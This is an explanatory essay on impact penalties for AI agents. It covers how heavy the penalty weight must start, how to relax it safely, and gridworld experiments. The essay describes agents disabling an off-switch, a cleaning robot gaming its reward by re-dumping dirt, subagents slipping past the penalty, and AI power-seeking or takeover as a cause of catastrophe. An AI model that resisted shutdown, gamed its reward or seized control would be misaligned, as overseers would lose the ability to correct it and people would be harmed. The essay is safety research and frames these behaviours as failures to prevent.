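The main reply to these objections is that a good measure would assign catastrophes a much higher impact than useful work. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) bases this on the claim that a badly chosen goal leads to catastrophe because it gives an AI a reason to gain power. An AI that wants paperclips would take control away from people because control would help it make paperclips, not because it wants to hurt them. If catastrophes usually come about this way, they involve a large gain in power, and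 a measure that counts gains in power will give them a high impact.

The first of the argument's two steps is that people who still have control over the future can still do reasonably well in it. TurnTrout contrasts humans with an imaginary agent that values only universes in which nobody has ever tied a shoe. For that agent, one tied shoe is a catastrophe, but no general measure would count it as a large impact. Human values seem less delicate. If something bad happens in one place, people with enough time, energy and resources can still make things better elsewhere. Most of what people would call a catastrophe therefore damages their ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

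The other step is that, realistically, an agent has a reason to take control from people only if doing so gives it more power to pursue its own goal. TurnTrout is fairly sure of this but allows exceptions. A goal that values harming people for its own sake would lead directly to catastrophe. An AI could also mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war without seeking power. The conjecture covers only one AI and leaves out the wider effects of many people deploying similar systems.

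The conjecture states that bad goals "tend to" lead to catastrophe because of incentives to seek power. Joe Collman points out in a comment on the post that removing these incentives might still leave other causes of catastrophe. Similarly, people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but giving them oxygen wouldn't save them. Collman suggests the stronger claim that, for a goal that isn't evil, any catastrophic best plan is catastrophic because of power-seeking. A penalty on power needs something like this claim.

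Even the stronger claim doesn't guarantee a safe band, because it doesn't give the distance. With the task score capped at 1, the modest plan is certain to come before the catastrophe if

$$\frac{I_c}{I_m} > \frac{1}{u_m}$$

If harmless work can earn a score of 0.5, a catastrophe must have more than twice its impact for the harmless work to come first as the penalty is lowered. At a score of 0.3, the catastrophe must have more than 3.3 times the impact, which is why the catastrophe in the second example, with only three times the impact, came first. At a score of 0.05, it must have more than 20 times the impact. This supports Armstrong and Levinstein's advice that a high score should be easy to reach.

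Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help with a wide range of goals, it doesn't follow that agents with those goals will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

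Unlike Thorstad, the agent here weighs only its task score and its impact, so unless designers build other values into the score, only the penalty holds it back. But a general argument that power is useful doesn't show whether a catastrophe takes twice as much power as useful work or a thousand times as much, and the safe band depends on that ratio.

The cap on the task score came up when Donald Hobson commented on TurnTrout's post about how the agent's choice changes. Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a task score of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would probably involve taking over the universe. He didn't want the agent to run it, and thought a hard cap on impact would be better than a weighted penalty. Under the formula, the plan scores higher than doing nothing at any λ below 10⁹⁵⁰, so no practical penalty would make the agent choose to do nothing instead.

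TurnTrout answered that the task score is bounded between 0 and 1. With that bound, Hobson's plan wouldn't beat doing nothing until λ fell below 10⁻⁵⁰, long after any ordinary useful plan would have. This settles the objection as long as the score is truly capped, so that a plan scores no higher once it has done the job.

Dividing every score by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would also put the scores between 0 and 1, but it wouldn't help. A useful plan with a score of 1 and an impact of 1 would then have a score of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and Hobson's plan would still offer vastly more score per unit of impact. TurnTrout's results imply this, since rescaling all the scores doesn't change the order in which plans appear. The reply to Hobson also depends on the plans satisfying a theorem about the gap between useful work and catastrophes, so bounding the scores isn't enough without that gap.

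### Exempting the effects that operators want

Some useful tasks have a large impact by their nature. Deflecting an asteroid that is about to hit the Earth changes the future enormously, so an agent under a general penalty may well refuse to do it until λ is very low. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the desired effect from the penalty. Operators can't list every harm in advance, but they usually have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want. If the penalty doesn't count that benefit, the agent incurs a smaller penalty for useful work and can do it while λ is still high.

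Their simplest exemption covers a message from the AI. Operators set up a second system that produces a random message if the AI is off, so any given message *O* is possible with or without the AI. The penalty then compares the two worlds on the assumption that the same message came out in both:

$$I = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid \text{on}, O) - P(V_w \mid \text{off}, O) \right|$$

The effects of the message itself now occur on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, so the message remains as dangerous as before. If it contained a drug design with a hidden fault, or persuaded its readers to give the AI more control, the penalty would not count those effects either. Operators still have to decide whether to act on what they read.

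Operators could also give the AI's message an ordinary explanation by putting a substitute in the box to answer if the AI were off, such as a person, a chatbot or a random selection of internet messages. A sensible message would then no longer prove that the AI was on. But the AI's safest course would be to imitate the substitute perfectly, which would make it no more useful than the substitute.

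To get more out of the AI, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt an announcement of success from the penalty. Suppose operators want stock market advice, and promise to announce "the AI's advice was good" if their fortune has grown tenfold after a year. Among worlds where the announcement is made, the penalty now compares those where the AI gave the advice with those where random advice happened to work. In a simpler version, the AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and operators announce success if that stock beats all the others. A random pick would succeed one time in a thousand. The AI can make success much more likely, as long as the rest of the world looks much as it would after a lucky guess.

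This works only for results that could plausibly happen without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein want the chance of success without it to be not too low, so that a world in which the operators succeed isn't especially strange. If success were almost impossible without the AI, the few comparison worlds that contained it might be bizarre, and resemblance to them would offer little protection.

The announcement is also only a rough sign of what operators want. This does little harm when the announcement is used to pick out ordinary worlds where things went well. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that telling the AI to make the announcement happen would be very dangerous. For instance, the AI might get the announcement by fraud or force without making anyone rich.

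Armstrong and Levinstein describe a scheme for aiming a laser at an asteroid in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate, and each cares only about worlds where the other is off. They argue that this still prevents harm, because escaping or hiding something dangerous in the coordinates would have a large impact in those worlds.

The scheme's weakness is that neither AI's penalty covers the actual world, where both are on. A rule such as "if the other AI is off, do nothing; if it is on, start a nuclear war" has a low impact by Alice's measure. Alice has no reason to follow it, since she is indifferent to what happens when Bob is on, but her penalty doesn't forbid it either. Armstrong and Levinstein raise this problem for an extension of the scheme in which each AI writes the code for another agent that acts in the world. They want those agents to learn general ideas of low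 impact that still apply when both AIs are on. The nuclear rule looks artificial, but they know of no easy way to exclude rules like it while keeping natural ones.

The two-AI scheme also depends on neither AI finding out about the other. If Alice and Bob were robots that could move around, each would soon see that the other was on, but would still have to act as if the other were off, and would need ever more complicated explanations for what it saw. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined at that point, and doubt that the robots would keep aiming the laser.

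## Where should the penalty start, and how small must each step be?

When a safe band exists, operators must start with a weight λ high enough to rule out a catastrophe on the first run, then lower it in steps small enough that none skips over the band.

### How heavy the first penalty must be

Because the task score can't exceed 1, the agent never chooses a plan whose weighted penalty λ*I* is greater than 1. A starting weight λ₀ is therefore safe if it puts every catastrophe over that limit:

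$$\lambda_0 > \frac{1}{I_{\text{cat}}}$$

Here $I_{\text{cat}}$ is the smallest measured impact of any catastrophe. In the three-plan example, the only catastrophe has an impact of 10, so any λ above 0.1 is a safe starting value. Starting at λ = 0.3, the agent would carry out the modest plan on its first run.

Operators may need a much heavier penalty to make sure the agent starts out idle, because even the gentlest active plan has to exceed the limit. If that plan has an impact of 0.001, a λ above 1,000 is enough. Safety doesn't require an idle start, but the heavier penalty leaves a margin for error if operators have misjudged $I_{\text{cat}}$.

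*Towards a New Impact Measure* (TurnTrout, 2018), the post that introduced AUP, applies the limit to single actions in Corollary 1. It defines a plan's penalty as a sum of absolute values, one for each action, so a later action can't cancel the penalty for an earlier one. Any plan that contains an action with a weighted penalty above 1 does worse than doing nothing. TurnTrout also uses this limit to forbid particular actions by giving them a penalty of 1.01.

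The limit covers everything the agent does only if past penalties count towards it. Suppose that pressing a button has a weighted penalty of 0.1 and is expected to add 0.5 to the task score. The agent never plans many presses at once. But if the button keeps failing, and each new plan ignores past penalties, the agent may keep pressing it forever. TurnTrout proposes adding all past penalties to any new plan that involves acting, while doing nothing still has no penalty. The total resets only after a very long period, such as 100 years.

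### When a heavy penalty fails to stop the agent

Even a penalty weight of a million has no effect on a plan whose measured impact is zero. In the 2018 post, TurnTrout tries to show that a useful action always has some measured impact. According to Theorem 1, an action that changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal must also change how well it could pursue some other goal, so AUP will measure a nonzero impact if it tracks every goal a computer could represent. One commenter on the post found the proof unclear. Even if the theorem holds, the impact may be tiny. A practical version of AUP also tracks only a short list of goals, so a harmful plan escapes the penalty if it doesn't change how well the agent could pursue any of them.

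The safe starting weight also depends on the cap on the task score. If the highest possible score is *U* instead of 1, the starting weight has to exceed $U/I_{\text{cat}}$. For example, a paperclip maker that scores one point per clip, up to a thousand, needs a starting weight a thousand times larger. Without a cap, no starting weight is certain to be large enough.

A penalty can also fail because its measure gives every action the maximum impact. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a measure that counts how many things an action affects. Twitching a thumb moves atoms, whose gravity very slightly disturbs other atoms on the far side of the galaxy. Every action therefore affects everything in its future and gets the same impact score.

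The outcome depends on how the measure treats inaction. If the modest plan and the catastrophe in the three-plan example both have an impact of 10, and doing nothing also counts as 10, perhaps because the AI's own circuits move electrons while it idles, all three totals fall by 10λ. The agent then chooses the catastrophe at every λ, because the catastrophe has the highest task score. If doing nothing counts as zero instead, the agent stays idle while λ is above 0.1. Below 0.1 it chooses the catastrophe, which has the same penalty as the modest plan and a higher task score. Starting with a high λ would keep the agent idle in this second case, but there would be no safe band of lower values where it chooses the modest plan.

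Measures that depend on the size of changes can reach their maximum too. The weather is chaotic, so even a small action may eventually alter the path of a hurricane. Arbital points out that an AI whose every action already scrambles next year's weather would incur no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose. The problem may also appear late. An AI with a crude model of the world predicts few consequences of its actions, so the penalty seems to work during training. When the AI later learns that everything it does affects everything else, the penalty stops distinguishing between plans, even though λ hasn't changed.

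The opposite fault is a penalty that takes up all of the agent's effort. Arbital describes a proposed penalty that was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero, making the penalty enormous in some far-fetched situations. The agent would have worked only on making those situations even less likely. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of an impact of 10¹² adds 1,000 to the expected impact. At λ = 1, reducing that chance by 0.1 per cent is worth as much to the agent as a perfect task score, and at a heavier weight it is worth more. A very heavy starting weight could therefore make the agent very active, unless the baseline gives inaction a penalty of zero. Arbital's rule is that the penalty for an unlikely event must not grow faster than its probability shrinks.

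### A paperclip as the unit of impact

Whether a penalty of λ = 100 is heavy depends on the units of impact. TurnTrout illustrates this with an exercise in which a team has proved that its agent can't choose a catastrophe until the impact allowance is at least twice the allowance that produces useful work. The team plans to start at *R* = 1 and raise the allowance modestly until the results are good. This plan is unsafe because the proof only establishes a ratio between the two allowances, so *R* = 1 may already be high enough to allow a catastrophe. If useful work becomes possible at an allowance of 0.001 and a catastrophe at 0.002, the first run uses 500 times the allowance at which a catastrophe becomes possible.

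TurnTrout suggests starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time. Operators can then justify the starting point without knowing the scale of the impact measure. They only need to believe that every catastrophe has more measured impact than making one paperclip, which is much easier to judge than whether a penalty of λ = 100 is heavy enough.

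In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the unit of impact is the penalty for signalling the agent's paperclip device. The agent recalculates this unit at every moment because the effect of a paperclip on its abilities may change. An agent might try to inflate the unit to enlarge its budget, so any action it expects to have this effect gets a prohibitive penalty of 1.01.

Making one paperclip might also happen to have an unusually large effect, so designers can calculate the penalty for 50 similar trivial acts and use the smallest figure above zero as the unit. They can also keep the smallest figure ever calculated. The unit only has to be no larger than the impact of a paperclip. If it comes out as zero, every action gets the 1.01 penalty, and operators can take the agent offline.

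A commenter on the post doubted that such an agent could do anything useful. People might be used to the paperclip device but slightly more likely to switch the agent off if it did anything else. Any other action would then count as a larger change in what the agent could achieve, and might exceed a small budget. The commenter also noted that a fixed penalty of 1.01 for every action would satisfy nearly all of TurnTrout's requirements for an impact measure. An idle, harmless start is therefore easy to arrange. The commenter thought the hard part was making a measure that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe and still lets the AI do some useful work.

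### A million steps and then a disaster

Armstrong and Levinstein compare two dials to illustrate their case of a million idle steps followed by a dangerous one. The first dial has a wide zone between "does nothing" and "dangerous", as people might expect. On the second, the two settings are almost next to each other.

A single step can jump over the safe band even when the band is wide. Suppose the operators of the agent in the three-plan example start at λ = 1,000,000 and subtract 1 each time. After 999,999 steps, λ is 1 and the agent is still idle. The millionth step brings λ to zero, which removes the penalty, and the agent causes the catastrophe. The safe band, from 0.6 down to 0.044, lies between the last two settings.

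Subtracting equal amounts causes the trouble, because the first step lowers λ by a millionth of its value and the last lowers it to zero. Halving λ instead lowers it by the same proportion at every step. From 1,000,000, the twentieth halving gives 0.95 and the twenty-first gives 0.48, which is inside the band.

Reducing λ by a fixed proportion partly answers Armstrong and Levinstein's objection that nobody knows how fast to approach the right weight. Whether the steps are small enough then depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of the band, not on where the band lies. Operators can use the same steps even if they don't know whether the right weight is 0.5 or 0.0005. But they still need some idea of that ratio, because halving λ can skip over a narrow band.

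### A band that halving skips

Suppose that the modest plan has a task score of 0.5 and an impact of 1, and the catastrophe has a score of 1 and an impact of 2.1. The agent starts the modest plan at λ = 0.5/1 = 0.5. It switches to the catastrophe at λ = (1 − 0.5)/(2.1 − 1), or about 0.455. Operators who halve λ from 100 see an idle agent at 0.78, and their next setting is 0.39:

| λ | Doing nothing | Modest plan | Catastrophe | Agent's choice |
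|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.781 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.64 | Nothing |
| 0.480 (skipped) | 0 | 0.02 | −0.01 | Modest plan |
| 0.391 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.18 | Catastrophe |

The operators followed the procedure correctly and checked the agent after every halving of the penalty, but the first action they saw it take caused a catastrophe.

A different starting value might have worked by luck. For example, halving from 60 gives 0.469 on the seventh step, which is inside the band. If the starting value is random on a logarithmic scale, halving lands in a band this narrow about 14 per cent of the time. Raising the allowance by 20 per cent per step would succeed about half the time, and raising it by slightly less than 10 per cent would always succeed.

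### A step size that can't skip the band

The buffer, α, describes how much room there is between useful work and catastrophe. Let $r_{\text{sat}}$ be the allowance at which the agent first chooses a satisfactory plan, and $r_{\text{cat}}$ the allowance at which it could first choose a catastrophic one. The agent has a buffer of α if

$$r_{\text{cat}} \ge (1+\alpha)\, r_{\text{sat}}$$

In the narrow example, the allowance runs from 2 to 2.2, so α is 0.1. In the original three-plan example, it runs from about 1.67 to 22.5, so α is 12.5. TurnTrout defines the buffer with an upper limit on $r_{\text{sat}}$ and a lower limit on $r_{\text{cat}}$, so designers can prove that a buffer exists without knowing either value exactly.

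If operators never multiply the allowance by more than 1+α in one step, they can't skip the band. If the agent hasn't yet done satisfactory work at allowance *r*, then *r* is below $r_{\text{sat}}$. The next allowance is at most (1+α)*r*, which is below $(1+\alpha)r_{\text{sat}}$ and therefore below $r_{\text{cat}}$, so the first run that reaches $r_{\text{sat}}$ must be safe. Equivalently, each step divides the penalty weight λ by at most 1+α. A buffer of α = 1 lets operators halve λ, while a buffer of α = 0.1 allows cuts of about 9 per cent. Operators might take slightly smaller steps, since two plans tie exactly at a switching point.

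The number of steps follows from the same inequality. After *n* steps the allowance has grown from $r_0$ to $r_0(1+\alpha)^n$. Setting this equal to $r_{\text{sat}}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(r_{\text{sat}}/r_0)}{\ln(1+\alpha)}$$

rounded up to a whole number. For a start at λ = 1,000,000 and useful work just below λ = 0.6, the results are:

| Buffer α | Largest cut in λ per step | Steps needed |
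|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 14 |
| 1 | 50% | 21 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 151 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1,440 |

Starting with a penalty a thousand times heavier adds only about ten halvings. A narrow buffer adds more runs, because once α is small, dividing α by ten requires about ten times as many. If each run requires training a new agent, 1,440 runs may be impractical. The rule also assumes that the agent finds the best plan at every weight, but a trained agent may change its behaviour abruptly for other reasons.

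With TurnTrout's paperclip method, raising the budget from *N* units to *N* + 1 multiplies the allowance by 1 + 1/*N*. Going from 1 unit to 2 doubles the allowance, which is too large a step unless the buffer α is at least 1. The steps become small enough once *N* reaches 1/α, so the unit must be small enough that the agent stays idle until the budget reaches 1/α units.

In the narrow example, α is 0.1, so useful work shouldn't begin until *N* is above 10. With a unit of 0.75, the agent is idle at *N* = 2, where the allowance is 1.5, and causes the catastrophe at *N* = 3, where the allowance is 2.25. With a unit of 0.15, the agent is idle up to *N* = 13 and carries out the modest plan at *N* = 14, where the allowance is 2.1.

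A very small unit makes the search safe but slow. If a paperclip has an impact of one millionth, the agent in the original example starts useful work only after about 1.7 million additions, compared with 21 doublings. Operators could add one unit at a time until *N* reaches 1/α and then multiply by 1+α. The multiplication shortens the long wait for useful work without exceeding the safe step. The additions before *N* reaches 1/α are larger than the rule allows, however, so operators would have to be sure that useful work starts only at a larger *N*.

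### Proving a buffer from four numbers

To use the rule, operators need a value for α before they start. TurnTrout's Theorem 11 derives one from limits on the scores and impacts, without a list of all the agent's plans. It uses four numbers:

- $I_{\text{cat}}$, a lower limit on the impact of every catastrophe
- $I_{\text{sat}}$, an upper limit on the impact of satisfactory plans, ignoring any plan that another plan outscores with no more impact
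- $u_{\text{low}}$, the lowest task score that counts as satisfactory
- $u_{\text{high}}$, the highest task score among those satisfactory plans

The first half of the argument limits how long operators might wait for satisfactory work. Moving from an unsatisfactory plan to the best satisfactory one raises the task score by more than $u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}}$ and adds at most $I_{\text{sat}}$ to the impact. By the switching-point formula, the agent prefers the satisfactory plan by the time the allowance reaches

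$$r_{\text{sat}} = \frac{I_{\text{sat}}}{u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}}}$$

The other half limits how early a catastrophe can come. Since its score is at most 1, no catastrophe beats doing nothing until the allowance reaches $I_{\text{cat}}$. Dividing this by $r_{\text{sat}}$ gives the simple criterion for a buffer of α:

$$\frac{I_{\text{cat}}}{I_{\text{sat}}}\,(u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}}) \ge 1+\alpha$$

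The refined criterion takes account of the fact that an agent with a satisfactory plan has less to gain from a catastrophe. Switching adds at most $1 - u_{\text{low}}$ to its score and at least $I_{\text{cat}} - I_{\text{sat}}$ to its impact. The criterion is then

$$\frac{I_{\text{cat}} - I_{\text{sat}}}{I_{\text{sat}}} \cdot \frac{u_{\text{high}} - u_{\text{low}}}{1 - u_{\text{low}}} \ge 1+\alpha$$

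In TurnTrout's example, satisfactory plans score from 0.4 to 0.7, and every catastrophe has at least 10 times their impact. The simple criterion gives 10 × 0.3 = 3, so the buffer α is 2. The refined criterion gives 9 × 0.3/0.6 = 4.5, so α is 3.5. TurnTrout reports 4.5, apparently by forgetting to subtract the 1. An exercise in the same post supports the lower figure. With scores from 0.5 to 0.7, TurnTrout calculates that a buffer of 2.6 needs an impact ratio of at least 10, which is correct only if the formula equals 1+α. Operators who relied on the reported buffer could raise the allowance by a factor of 5.5 per step, when the true buffer permits only a factor of 4.5.

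The refined limit on catastrophes is higher than the simple one only when the impact ratio exceeds $1/u_{\text{low}}$, though TurnTrout also states that it is always higher. If satisfactory scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 and catastrophes have only twice the impact, the simple criterion guarantees a buffer of 0.6, while the refined one guarantees none. Both limits are valid, so operators can use whichever gives the larger buffer.

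Accepting worse work makes it easier to prove a buffer. If operators in TurnTrout's example accepted a score of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the simple criterion would give 10 × 0.5 = 5, and α would rise from 2 to 4. A high minimum standard makes a buffer harder to prove. The agent may find a gentle plan that scores just below the standard and keep it for a long time, because a satisfactory plan would score only slightly higher.

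A buffer can exist even when the theorem does not guarantee one. In the narrow example, with a minimum score of 0.1, the simple criterion gives 2.1 × 0.4 = 0.84, which is below 1 and so guarantees no buffer. The true buffer is 0.1.

If designers knew the actual impact figures as well as their ratio, they could skip the search. If $I_{\text{sat}}$ is 1 and $I_{\text{cat}}$ is 10 in TurnTrout's example, the agent does satisfactory work by the time the allowance reaches 3.3, and it cannot cause a catastrophe until the allowance reaches 15. Setting λ at 0.3 would then make the first run safe and useful, even if the designers had overestimated every impact by a common factor below 4.5. Gradual relaxation protects against larger overestimates because it can start far below the estimated allowance.

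### Who could know the four numbers

Designers choose $u_{\text{low}}$ when they decide what work is good enough. They could estimate $u_{\text{high}}$ and $I_{\text{sat}}$ by calculating the task score and measured impact of an ordinary way of doing the job, such as a competent person's method. One such plan is enough for the simple criterion, but the refined criterion also requires a limit on the impact of satisfactory plans that nobody has thought of.

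Nobody can calculate $I_{\text{cat}}$ in the same way, because it has to hold for every catastrophe the agent could cause. TurnTrout accepts that designers would have to estimate the impact ratio by informal reasoning, but considers this better than assuming the penalty is "probably severe enough". An estimate gives designers a specific claim they can try to disprove. If someone finds a catastrophic plan with only three times the impact of useful work, the assumed ratio of 10 is wrong.

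Failing to find such a plan is weaker evidence. A commenter under the 2018 post objected to the defense that nobody could think of a case where an impact measure failed. The commenter wouldn't be surprised if such a case existed when the measure doesn't capture the underlying idea of impact, and asked for an argument that covers all possible cases. A lower limit on the impact of every catastrophe needs the same kind of argument.

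The agent's search for plans makes an informal estimate less reliable. According to Arbital, when a penalty rules out the best plan, the next best may be a similar one that slips through a gap in the definition of impact. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes an unpenalized second agent that exploits such a gap. If a catastrophic plan can do the same, the true $I_{\text{cat}}$ may be close to zero, whatever the designers estimated. A more capable agent also has more plans to search, so a limit that held for one system may not hold for its successor.

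Operators who are unsure of the ratio can plan for a lower one, which adds a modest number of steps. If they believe it is 10 but plan for 5, the simple criterion in TurnTrout's example gives a buffer of 0.5 instead of 2, and going from λ = 1,000,000 to below 0.6 takes 36 steps instead of 14. If the ratio might be below 3.3, the simple criterion no longer guarantees any buffer, so operators would have to justify their step size another way, such as by statistical estimates from harm seen in earlier runs.

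## What have experiments with different penalty strengths found?

Researchers have trained agents under different penalty weights and measured how much of a task each one completed and how much damage it caused. The results give operators some idea of what to expect when they can't prove that a buffer exists. In simple worlds, a heavier penalty usually made agents more cautious, but in busier ones, some agents did serious damage at weights where they could barely do the task.

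### Five small worlds

The experimental case for lowering λ comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. They tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. Each world has a task and a side effect to avoid:

| World | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach a goal square | Pushing a crate into a corner for good |
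| Damage | Reach a goal square | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
| Correction | Reach a goal square | Disabling an off-switch |
| Offset | Save a vase from the end of a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt |
| Interference | Reach a goal square | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

A run lasts at most 20 steps, and completing the task earns a reward of 1. If the agent causes the side effect, the researchers subtract 2 from a performance score that the agent never sees. An agent that completes the task but causes the side effect therefore scores −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get for doing nothing.

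The agent's penalty depends on 30 auxiliary goals, each with a random reward between 0 and 1 for every state of the world. The default penalty strength, λ, is 0.67. Turner and colleagues trained agents at other values of λ and counted how often they finished the task and how often they caused the side effect.

### Why the agent never finishes above λ = 1

When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal square in any world that had one. This follows from how AUP scores the last move. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and every $Q_i(s,a)$ is zero. The penalty for that move is then

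$$\sum_i \left| 0 - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right| = \sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing) = \text{Scale}(s)$$

Dividing by Scale gives an impact of exactly 1, so reaching the goal gives the agent a net reward of 1 − λ. At the default weight, this reward is 0.33. At λ = 1.1 it is −0.1, so the agent stays away from the goal.

The threshold is the same whichever auxiliary goals the researchers sample, and they could calculate it before training an agent. Earlier moves may also have a small penalty, so the agent might start doing useful work only at a penalty strength somewhat below 1. A robot that carries a cup and then waits for its next job has no fixed threshold, because finishing the job doesn't end its ability to do other things. The experiments confirm that a heavy penalty can keep an agent from finishing its task, but the first useful setting is unusually easy to find in gridworlds.

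### When side effects come back

Small values of λ brought the side effect back only in the Options world. There, the agent's shortest route to the goal pushes the crate down into a corner, where nobody can get it out. A slightly longer route pushes the crate sideways and leaves it retrievable.

Both routes earn the full reward, so the harmful one only saves the agent a little time. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 0.4 per cent. If the safe route takes two more steps, the harmful one is worth at most 1 − 0.996², or about 0.008, more to the agent. If the harmful route also has 0.1 more impact, then by the switching-point formula the agent would choose it only when λ fell below 0.08, far below the threshold at 1.

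Conditions in this world therefore favor gradual relaxation. In the three-plan example, the catastrophe raised the task score by 0.4, about 50 times as much as the shortcut does here. An agent that could do its job much better by causing harm would start causing harm at a higher λ.

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports the same experiment but drops the word "seemingly" from the claim that designers can lower λ until the agent is effective.

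The right λ also depended on how much the agent valued later rewards. When Turner and colleagues made the agent more short-sighted, its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals depended heavily on where it stood, so even moving incurred a large penalty. A λ that suited one agent could therefore keep a more short-sighted one from acting in the same world.

### Evidence for raising the budget step by step

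The first version of the paper, from February 2019, used the impact budget *N* instead of λ. One unit of budget was a hundredth of Scale, so λ = 100/*N*. The default budget of 150 corresponds to λ = 0.67. The agent never finished when *N* was below 100.

Turner and colleagues wrote that the agent seemed to become steadily less cautious as *N* rose, and Turner described raising *N* step by step as "experimentally supported".

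The sweep supports the assumption behind the method better than it supports the method itself. The researchers trained a new agent for each setting, so no operator changed the penalty on a running agent. Each new run reset the world, so a crate stuck in a corner did no lasting harm. The researchers also learned where side effects began by training agents at settings that caused them. Operators of a real system can't do that, because they are trying to avoid even one bad run.

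The first version also contains a worked example in which the step-by-step method succeeds. A vacuum robot earns $0.5^k$ for sucking up dirt for the *k*th time. Its designers want it to clean the floor, but it can earn more by dumping the dirt and sucking it up again. The unit of impact here is the penalty for an action that forces the robot to stand idle for a turn. Sucking up dirt then costs 1/(*N*γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. The robot therefore continues only while

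$$0.5^k > \frac{1}{N\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad k < \log_2(N\gamma)$$

With γ = 0.996, the robot does nothing at *N* = 1 or 2. At *N* = 3 or 4 it cleans the floor once and stops, and from *N* = 5 it starts to cheat by adding cycles of dumping and cleaning. Operators who raised *N* one unit at a time would stop at 3 and get what they wanted. If they overshot, they would see one extra cycle, and each doubling of *N* would add one more.

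This example works because the robot misbehaves in small steps, each worth half as much as the last. Even here, Turner and colleagues found that the robot doesn't always behave as intended. For instance, if new dirt keeps arriving, the robot can often do better by waiting.

### The off-switch that the penalty missed

In Correction, the agent shuts down unless it disables the off-switch within its first two steps. It can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is to leave the task undone. The version of AUP that learns purely from experience left the task undone only when λ was above 1, where it had no reason to reach the goal. Below 1 it disabled the switch, so no value of λ made this agent both useful and safe.

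AUP ought to penalize disabling the switch heavily, since an agent that is off can't achieve anything. Turner and colleagues explain the failure with a single auxiliary goal that gives one point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can expect

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

points, which is 250 when γ is 0.996. If it does nothing for one step, AUP assumes that it will then do its best for the auxiliary goal. The best it could do is disable the switch on the second step, which is still in time, so its expected total falls only to γ/(1 − γ), or 249.

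The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is a difference of 1 point. Staying on and shutting down differ by 250 points, so the penalty leaves out nearly all of the effect. Dividing by Scale, which is 249 here, and multiplying by the default weight of 0.67 reduces the penalty to about 0.003. The agent then earns 0.33 for reaching the goal.

A second version of AUP avoided the mistake by planning ahead with a perfect simulator. It simulated the agent acting once and then doing nothing up to the ninth step, and compared the result with doing nothing throughout. If the action disables the switch, the agent is still on at the end of the first simulation but off at the end of the second, so the penalty covers the action's whole effect. At λ = 0.67, this version left the switch alone and also passed the other four worlds.

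Both versions used the same weight, so the success came from the better comparison. The planning agent leaves the task unfinished because there is no safe way to finish it, but an operator following the procedure might conclude that the penalty is still too high and undo that success by lowering λ further.

### Penalties that fail at every weight tested

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested several impact measures in similar gridworlds in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). For each measure, they tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 in worlds where completing the task earned a reward of 50. They reported results for the weight that gave the best performance, averaged over 20 repetitions.

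A measure that fails at its best weight must do at least as badly at the other seven, so these results show which measures failed at all eight weights, but not how behaviour changed from one weight to the next.

One of these measures penalized the agent only for making it hard to return to the baseline state. In a world like Options, it scored 0, where 1 was the best possible behaviour and 0 was the harm the researchers wanted to avoid. Pushing the box sideways leaves the agent on the wrong side of it, so the agent can't restore the starting position exactly, even though it can move the box back. Pushing the box into a corner can't be reversed either. Both actions get the maximum penalty of 1, so changing the weight never makes the agent prefer the safe route. Relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent can no longer reach, and the measure used in AUP both came close to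 a perfect score in the same world.

A bad baseline also caused failures at every weight. In another world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and removing the dish doesn't affect how quickly the agent can reach its goal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the sushi alone. When Krakovna and colleagues penalized changes from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt and scored 0 with both relative reachability and the AUP measure.

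Taking the sushi doesn't slow the agent down, so even a very light penalty for letting the person eat it can make the agent interfere. A heavier penalty strengthens that incentive, so starting with a large λ wouldn't make this agent safe.

Krakovna and colleagues also chose the best weight using a hidden score for the designers' true preferences, including side effects, which real operators wouldn't have. If operators had such a score for every possible harm, they could reward the agent with it directly and wouldn't need an impact penalty. The tested weights are also spaced by a factor of about three, so this search could miss a safe range narrower than that.

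### Larger worlds with living patterns

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) reports results for each penalty weight tested. SafeLife is a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent either builds patterns of living cells in marked places or removes unwanted red ones. The green patterns nearby are often fragile, and the agent gets no reward for leaving them alone, so damage to them measures its side effects.

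Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. A careful agent can ignore these, since the yellow patterns grow back if something disturbs them.

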